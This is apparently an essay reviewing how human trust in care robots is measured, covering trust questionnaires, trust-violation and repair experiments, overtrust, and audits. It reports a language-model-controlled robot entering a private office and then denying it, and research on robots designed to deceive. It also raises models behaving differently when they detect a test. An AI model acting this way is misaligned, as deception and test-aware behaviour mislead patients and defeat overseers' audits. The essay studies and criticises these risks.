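Korpan (2024), in *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust*, argues that the MDMT and similar questionnaires reflect the views of the wrong people. The MDMT's words came from earlier research, largely by established roboticists, and its participants came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In one validation study, 76.5% described themselves as non-Hispanic White or Euro-American. Participants also judged robots from short written descriptions, so the results may not apply to people who interact with real robots.

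Korpan, a computer scientist at Hunter College in New York, proposes that the people a robot is meant to serve should help write the questionnaire:

1. They identify what affects their trust, and the researchers turn this into questions.
2. They do something with the robot in person and answer the questions.
3. They rate each question as essential, useful or unnecessary, and say in interviews whether the questions let them express how much they trusted the robot.
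4. The researchers revise the questions and repeat the process until the list settles.

Korpan knew of no trust questionnaire developed this way. The closest example was a study that used a card game to interview older adults about robot assistants. It found that privacy, control, companionship and scepticism mattered to their trust. The MDMT has no item on privacy or control, so a patient who is content with her robot's manners but hates being watched would have to express this through her rating of a word such as "considerate".

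This is a strong reason to add questions for particular groups, but a weaker reason to replace the MDMT. Researchers chose its words, but ordinary people sorted them into categories and named the categories. If every hospital used its own questionnaire, nobody could compare the results. A hospital could use the 20 standard items and add a few that its patients helped write. It is more urgent to test the items on people who live with a robot, because reading a four-minute story doesn't make someone vulnerable in the way that depending on a robot for medicine does.

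### A rival that leaves out kindness

*Mortal vs. Machine* (2025) proposes a ten-item scale for comparing a robot with a human in the same job, such as an autonomous forklift and a forklift driver. People rate both on identical statements, from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 7 ("Strongly Agree"). Five statements are about ability, for example that the robot or human is reliable and knows enough to do the work. The other five are about "value congruence", which means that the robot or human weighs things up as the person rating it would:

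- It applies consistent rules.
- I never have to worry about whether it will follow agreed procedures.
- It is fair in its dealings with others.
- Its decisions reflect priorities similar to mine.
- Its trade-offs match my priorities.

The scale leaves out benevolence because, *Mortal vs. Machine* argues, current robots can't have real goodwill, and people often say that questions about it don't apply. When a robot seems kind, people are in effect judging its designers. The paper also avoids words such as "honesty" because a robot arm does not lie. In the paper's example, nurses on a children's ward overrode a drug-dispensing robot that gave the right doses but kept waking the children because it put speed ahead of quiet. Value congruence describes this complaint well, since people can object to a robot's priorities without thinking it unkind.

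But a robot can share someone's priorities and still act wrongly. If the patient's son wants her kept quiet and the robot gives her more sedatives than she needs, he could give it the highest score for matching his priorities. With the MDMT, he would at least have to rate whether the robot is ethical, though he could answer that dishonestly or badly too.

Ratings of the five statements can also conflict. The patient in the pain-medication case might give the robot 7 for consistent rules, 7 for following procedures, 4 for fairness, and 1 for each of the two statements about her own priorities. The average is 4, the middle of the scale, which doesn't show her complaint that the robot followed the rules but ignored what mattered to her.

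The argument against asking about honesty is also weaker for robots that run on language models. In tests by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, a model controlling a simulated robot entered a private office and then denied it. A patient would want to know about this whether or not philosophers would call it lying, and it would be natural to say that the robot was not "candid".

*Mortal vs. Machine* presents no new data and states that its scale has not yet been fully validated. The scale's main advantage over the MDMT is that every statement should make sense for both a human and a robot, but Ullman's dissertation also tested the MDMT on both. The scale is also no shorter than the MDMT's ten-item form. It would suit a warehouse that wants to know why workers dislike a new forklift. The MDMT is the better choice for a care robot. Patients may tell the robot private things and depend on it when they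 are in pain, so a hospital needs to know whether they think it is honest and considerate.

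## Does moral trust follow how the robot behaves?

A patient's ratings of her robot are useful to a hospital only if they change when the robot's behaviour does. A low score is a warning if moral trust falls whenever a robot lies or cheats. But people may also trust a robot for its large eyes and gentle voice, in which case a high score is weak evidence that it deserves their trust.

### When trust falls

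To compare reactions to a selfish robot and an incompetent one, researchers need two failures that do the same damage. Khavas, Perkins and colleagues (2021), in *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot*, planned such a comparison for a search-and-rescue task. Trivedi, Khavas and Robinette (2022), in *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment*, describe the online game, in which a person and a robot look for hidden targets over ten rounds:

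| Target | Team's score | Finder's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Gold star | +100 | 0 |
| Red circle | −100 | 0 |
| Pink triangle | −100 | +100 |

A robot that collects red circles is bad at the job, while one that collects pink triangles benefits itself at the team's expense. The team loses 100 points either way. In each round, the player decides whether to accept the robot's score before seeing what the robot collected, so the decision is a sign of trust.

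About 100 people played, and Trivedi and colleagues report a significant effect of the moral violation in their preliminary results. In a later full comparison, *Do Humans Trust Robots that Violate Moral Trust?* (2024), Khavas and colleagues found that a moral violation damaged trust more than a performance violation with the same consequences.

In *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes*, Nagy, Khavas and colleagues (2025) used a similar game. The player and a robot called Pepper collect coins in a maze for seven rounds. After each round, both choose whether to put their coins into a team score or keep them, without seeing the other's choice. The game multiplies the two contributions, so the team gets nothing if either contributes nothing. Pepper cooperates for the first three rounds. In the last four, it either finds no coins but chooses to share, or finds coins and keeps them.

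An early analysis of this experiment looked at the players whose robot made no apology or excuse. They rated it on version 2 of the MDMT, here with a scale from 1 to 7:

| Score | Robot that found nothing | Robot that kept its coins |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.90 | 5.05 |
| Reliable | 3.61 | 3.26 |
| Ethical | 4.00 | 3.10 |
| Transparent | 3.87 | 3.26 |
| Benevolent | 3.70 | 2.91 |
| Overall | 3.81 | 3.62 |

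The overall scores did not differ significantly, which conflicts with the finding that moral violations hurt trust more. But players rated the selfish robot significantly more competent and significantly less ethical, transparent and benevolent. A researcher with only the overall score would have concluded that it made no difference whether the robot failed or cheated. The Reliable scores did not differ significantly, perhaps because "dependable" can mean either that a teammate can do its job or that it keeps its word.

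The players' choices also suggest that moral trust follows how the robot behaves. In the last round, 61% of players with the selfish robot kept their own coins, compared with 22% of those with the incompetent one, although sharing was equally useless with both. The early analysis found no significant difference in these choices, but it included the first four rounds, before players could have reacted to the robot's behavior.

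Jelínek and Fischer (2023), in *Trust regulation in Social Robotics*, ran a similar study in Denmark with a physical robot 32 centimetres tall. A hidden operator controlled the robot, which mimed or described words for a person to guess, and the person could win or lose a chocolate. The robot was a good partner at first, but later it became mean and suddenly betrayed its teammate by playing against them. Participants filled in the MDMT after each of the game's five stages. Moral trust fell significantly between the first stage and the betrayal (p = .003), but performance trust did not (p = .07).

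Technical problems left usable data from only 14 of the 24 participants. With so few people, the study could have missed a small fall in performance trust, so a p-value of .07 is poor evidence that it stayed the same. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, and just before the betrayal the robot explained its own limitations. Jelínek and Fischer expected that explanation to lower trust, so the betrayal may not account for the whole fall in trust.

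Performance trust can follow a robot's behaviour closely. In *People Dynamically Update Trust When Interactively Teaching Robots* (2023), Chi and Malle had 220 people teach a simulated robot over 15 trials. People adjusted their trust from one trial to the next according to the robot's progress, taking the difficulty of the task into account. They became more willing to rely on the robot for new tasks only if it learned quickly. People teaching a robot can easily see its mistakes, but a patient usually cannot see whether her robot has repeated what she told it in confidence, so she has much less evidence on which to base her moral trust.

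### Apologies, explanations and justifications

A robot that has lost someone's trust can try to regain it through words, actions or both. The World Economic Forum (2023) describes an experiment in which 240 people worked with a robot that made mistakes and then apologised, denied the mistake, explained it or promised to do better. After three mistakes, none of these responses fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. This seems reasonable, since repeated mistakes are good evidence that the robot will make more.

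In the coin game, Pepper sent a message after each failure. It apologised, denied responsibility, explained itself, offered compensation, or did not address the failure. Nagy and colleagues found that offering compensation was the most effective overall. It increased people's trust and their willingness to work with the robot again, and made them less uncomfortable.

Moral trust was harder to restore. In the early analysis, players whose robot had kept its coins gave it these average moral scores:

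| Pepper's response | Moral trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Silence | 3.09 |
| Explanation | 2.80 |
| Compensation | 2.46 |
| Denial | 2.45 |
| Apology | 1.90 |

None of Pepper's messages did better than silence, although the differences between individual responses were not statistically reliable. A likely reason is that Pepper apologized and then kept its coins again in the next round, which gave players reason to doubt its sincerity as well as its generosity.

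The Danish robot also apologised, but then behaved well, and trust rose significantly (p = .01). Jelínek and Fischer deliberately combined the two because an apology alone can be empty. Their experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the apology from the effect of the good behaviour. Comparing the results with those of the coin game suggests that behaviour matters more, but the games differed in too many ways to settle this.

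In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf (2025) had people play games in person with a Pepper robot that either played badly or cheated. Cheating reduced moral trust more than bad play did, while bad play affected performance trust. After either failure, people were more uncomfortable when the robot denied it than when it apologized or offered compensation. People who were generally inclined to trust were more receptive to apologies, so a hospital can't assume that the same wording will suit every patient.

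Some explanations excuse an action and others justify it, a distinction that Malle and Scheutz consider essential to moral communication. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, compared the two kinds in a simulated military mission. Each of 44 students followed a partner, either a soldier or a four-legged robot, through an area containing explosives. One exploded a few metres ahead, without hurting anyone. The partner later acknowledged that it had exposed the student to danger and gave one of two reasons:

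- Error: its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive.
- Choice: it had advised the quickest route because they were losing time.

Every student completed two missions, one with each explanation, and rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5 at three points:

| Quality | Explanation | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
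| Ability | Error | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability | Choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | Error | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence | Choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity | Error | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity | Choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Kox and colleagues conclude that the error explanation repaired all three qualities, though ability recovered less than halfway. Benevolence and integrity returned almost exactly to where they had started. The choice explanation repaired neither, and benevolence fell further. Students reacted the same way to the human and the robot. Every partner gave an explanation, so some of the recovery might have happened without one, but this can't account for the difference between the two explanations' effects.

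The further fall in benevolence is an example of trust working properly, because the students had learned that their partner would put speed ahead of their safety. But a robot that had chosen to take a risk could win back more trust by blaming its sensor than by telling the truth, so designers who choose explanations by how much trust they restore may end up choosing false ones.

Kox and colleagues also object that earlier experiments mostly used robots that were greedy or broke promises for no clear reason, although real robots have no such motives. A care robot is more likely to lose a patient's trust through a trade-off, such as putting the rule about permission ahead of her pain relief.

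### Trust that the robot has not earned

Malle, Fischer and colleagues, in *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, explain how people come to expect too much of robots. In humans, certain abilities go together. Someone who can tutor a child can also tell when the child is choking, but a robot may only be able to tutor. Someone who asks "How are you?" can normally answer it too, but a robot may only be playing a recording. People infer one ability from another so habitually that they do it with machines too.

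A robot's appearance has similar effects. Arms, fingers and a torso lead people to think that a robot can perceive, learn and act. Eyelashes, skin and clothing lead them to credit it with emotions and even with knowing right from wrong. A manufacturer might therefore be able to raise a robot's moral ratings by redesigning its face. People also respond to the role a robot seems to have. In one study that Malle and colleagues describe, people were willing to unlock a university dormitory for a talking robot that appeared to be delivering food.

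They wrote before robots ran on large language models. A robot can now answer when someone asks how it is, which removes one of these mismatches but makes another more serious. The tests by Bhamidipaty and colleagues showed that a model can answer well in writing but behave much worse when it controls a robot. A patient who hears her robot explain why toddlers must not have knives will naturally assume it won't give one to a toddler.

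A warm manner can also win trust. In *What's on your mind?*, Ning, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2026) had 40 people discuss personal concerns with a robot called Navel, which helped them interpret symbolic cards. With half of them, Navel had lively facial expressions, used their names, remembered earlier topics and thanked them for being its "research buddy". With the rest, it kept a neutral face and thanked them for their participation. Everyone saw the same cards in the same order, with the same basic interpretations.

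After each of three rounds, people rated their cognitive trust (belief that the robot is competent and reliable) and their affective trust (belief that it cares about them and is emotionally close to them). These overlap with performance trust and moral trust but are not the same, since a robot can be honest without being emotionally close to anyone.

| Kind of trust | Neutral robot | Warm robot | Difference |
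|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 4.30 | 4.63 | Not significant (p = .087) |
| Affective | 4.36 | 5.07 | Significant (p = .009) |

Affective trust also rose from 4.51 after the first round to 4.86 after the third, while cognitive trust did not change significantly. People became more certain of both ratings. But Navel had only talked to them, and no round tested whether it would put anyone's interests first, so their growing confidence that it cared was based on its manner. Each round used a different card, which may explain some of the increase, and three conversations in under an hour are poor evidence of how trust would develop over months of living with a robot.

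Ning and colleagues did not aim to maximise trust. They warn that too much affective trust could leave people feeling betrayed if a robot passed on their disclosures without their consent.

People may also rely on a robot after seeing it fail. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. Everyone followed the robot out, although half had just seen it perform badly as a guide. The study concerns performance more than morality, but it shows that a bad experience may have little effect on what people do under pressure.

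Telling people the truth about a robot does not reliably prevent overtrust. Malle and colleagues cite a study in which children who saw that a robot was only a mechanism kept treating it socially. In another, people automatically took the visual perspective of a very humanlike robot even when researchers had told them it was a wax figure. Malle and colleagues therefore recommend "restrained design", in which designers leave out signals that imply abilities the robot lacks and add new abilities in small steps.

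Their good example is the Roomba, whose owners could see what each new model did to the floor. Their bad example is Pepper, which had a humanlike body and an advertised "emotional engine" but, they say, no internal model of emotion. Names matter too, and "Traffic Jam Assist" suggests a more limited system than "auto-pilot". They concede that small steps can fail. A driver may stop paying attention once a car handles most situations, and then be unable to take over in time. A care robot could cause the same problem if nurses stopped checking on its patients.

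### Robots designed to deceive

Overtrust can arise by accident, but some researchers have studied how a robot could mislead people on purpose. Arkin and colleagues adopt a definition from biology, in which deception is a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator. They give military uses as the obvious case, but also suggest that a rescue robot might need to deceive a panicking victim, or that a care robot might need to deceive a patient with Alzheimer's disease who would otherwise refuse treatment. They argue that a robot may have to deceive in such cases to act morally.

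The definition fits a robot hiding from an enemy better than it fits these examples, where the victim or patient is supposed to benefit. That matters because the easiest way to excuse a robot that deceives a patient for its owner's convenience is to say the deception was for the patient's own good.

Their method comes from interdependence theory, which social psychologists use to describe a situation by what each party gains or loses from every combination of actions. Deception is worth considering when one party's result depends heavily on the other's actions and their interests conflict. The robot then looks for a false signal that would make the other party misjudge the choices. In their example, a robot hides down one corridor and leaves tracks leading to another. Arkin and colleagues argue that success depends on how well the robot models the particular individual it wants to deceive.

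They warn that others could use these techniques for "nefarious purposes". They expect the techniques to develop further anyway, and ask professional societies to discuss beforehand what rules should constrain designers. This raises the question of whether they should be developing the techniques themselves. Saying that the techniques will develop anyway is a weak defence, since it would excuse almost any dangerous research. They also list ways of resisting deception as important to study, and that work would be easier to defend.

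Deception is also a basic problem for any questionnaire about trust. On the MDMT, people rate how sincere a robot seems, and a robot that deceives them successfully will seem sincere. Trust falls only when someone discovers the deception, so the robot that deceives most skilfully would get the best score. A language model with detailed information about a patient could deceive her better than anything Arkin and colleagues built, because it can adapt what it says to her.

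### Trusted or trustworthy

Trustworthiness consists of the qualities that justify trusting an agent, whether or not anyone does. People can therefore be right or wrong to trust a robot, and right or wrong to distrust it:

| | Trustworthy | Not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted** | A reminder robot tells the patient whenever a relative is watching through its camera. She believes that it always will, and she is right. | A charming companion robot promises to keep secrets and sends every conversation to its manufacturer. The patient confides in it. |
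| **Not trusted** | A robot rightly withholds morphine until a doctor has approved it. The patient concludes that it doesn't care about her. | A robot denies having entered a private room. The patient has seen it there and stops believing what it says. |

Improving a robot's image would help patients who wrongly distrust a good robot, but it would harm those who have rightly stopped believing a dishonest one. A company that aims only to raise trust scores cannot tell whether it is helping or harming patients. The sensible aim is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the robot can and will do.

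Trust also varies from one matter to another. A patient may rightly trust her robot to fetch help and wrongly trust it to keep a secret, so a hospital should compare her expectations with the robot's conduct one matter at a time. Suppose it asks patients how often they think their robot would do two things, and then stages both situations 100 times:

| Conduct | Patients' average estimate | Result in the tests | Verdict |
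|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a confidence when a relative asks | 95% | 70% | Too much trust |
| Gets help when a patient is in severe pain | 60% | 98% | Too little trust |

Both of the patients' estimates were badly wrong, but averaging them makes the patients seem only slightly too cautious. The two estimates average 77.5%, and the two results average 84%.

### Evidence from outside the questionnaire

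The hospital has to fill in the third column of that table by observing the robot, not by asking patients. It needs to observe mainly hard cases, because almost any robot will behave well when nothing is at stake. A hard case puts two demands in conflict or gives the robot something to gain by behaving badly. For example, a son might ask the robot what his mother said about him, or a doctor's instructions might leave a patient in agony. The moral Turing test measures whether a machine behaves as well as people do, but the hospital needs to know whether the robot behaves as its patients expect. Formal proofs can verify some of the robot's choices, but not its perception.

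Reliance is what people do with the robot. Researchers can count how often patients follow its advice, check its work, override it or tell it something private. In the coin game, the measure was players' decisions about sharing. People can rely on a robot without trusting it, as when a patient with no other carer depends on a robot that she thinks is dishonest. But comparing reliance with trust ratings can help researchers spot inaccurate ratings. If patients rate a robot as sincere and still hide their missed pills from it, the ratings are probably too high.

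Audits can reveal robot behaviour that patients never see. An auditor might compare what the robot told people with its logs, check where its recordings went, and read the instructions its makers gave it. Some audits should take place without warning during ordinary use, because a language model may detect a test and behave differently.

Incident records can include failures too rare to show up in a limited number of tests. But they include only failures that somebody notices and reports, and people who trust a robot too much are less likely to do either, so a fall in complaints could mean that the robot has improved or that patients have stopped checking.

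### Two US defence programmes

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, has tried to measure ethical performance more directly. Its ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) is separate from Google DeepMind's benchmark of the same name. In 2024, DARPA chose seven organisations to develop ways of measuring how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to act in it. They were to build software that generates many variations of a scenario with increasing ethical difficulty. One of them, CoVar, proposed to represent each scenario and the commander's intent as a network of facts, and to calculate a difficulty rating from that network.

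Rating the difficulty of situations is a good idea, because a robot that handles 99 easy cases and fails a hard one should not get the same score as one that does the opposite. But the rating depends on what the scale's designers think makes a situation hard. If they overlook something, such as a fighter who is trying to surrender, a robot could score well and still be dangerous.

DARPA's In the Moment program, announced in 2022, deals with decisions on which experts disagree, such as whom to treat first after an attack. Its researchers identify attributes that influence people's decisions, such as willingness to take risks, and build algorithms that match a particular person's attributes. In the planned evaluation, medical professionals would see decisions without knowing whether a human or an algorithm had made them, and say whether they would delegate to the decision-maker.

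*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) introduces 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness and moral desert (the idea that some people deserve treatment more than others). The researchers found that instructions could shift several open language models towards a chosen attribute without further training.

This is useful if an army wants a system to decide as a trusted medic would, but it could just as easily make the system match a medic with bad judgment. Willingness to delegate is also a measure of trust, though the blind comparison is better than most such measures because a robot's face and voice can't affect it. A similar test for a care robot could show patients what two unnamed carers did on a difficult night and ask which one they would want.

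### An order for combining the measures

The order matters because each measure is easier to interpret once the earlier ones are in place. A hospital could proceed like this:

1. Agree with patients, families and staff on what the robot should do in a set of hard cases, and record where they disagree.
2. Test the robot's conduct in those cases, first in simulation and then physically with staff playing the patients. Reject it if it fails badly, however much people like it.
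3. Let a small number of patients use it under supervision. Give them the MDMT, and ask how they expect it to behave in the cases from step 2.
4. Compare their expectations with the test results. Where trust is too high, change the robot's appearance, manner or role, or restrict what it can do. Where trust is too low, let people see more of its good conduct.
5. Record what patients rely on it for, and check whether this fits their answers.
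6. Once it is in regular use, audit it and keep an incident record. Repeat the conduct tests after every software update.

Assessing the robot's conduct comes before measuring trust because the hospital can't tell whether a high trust score is warranted until it knows how the robot behaves. This order also protects patients, who should not have to find out by experience that a robot is dishonest. Staged testing is the expensive part, and a small care home could not afford it for every update. Homes could share the results if they use the same model, run the same software and give the robot the same instructions.
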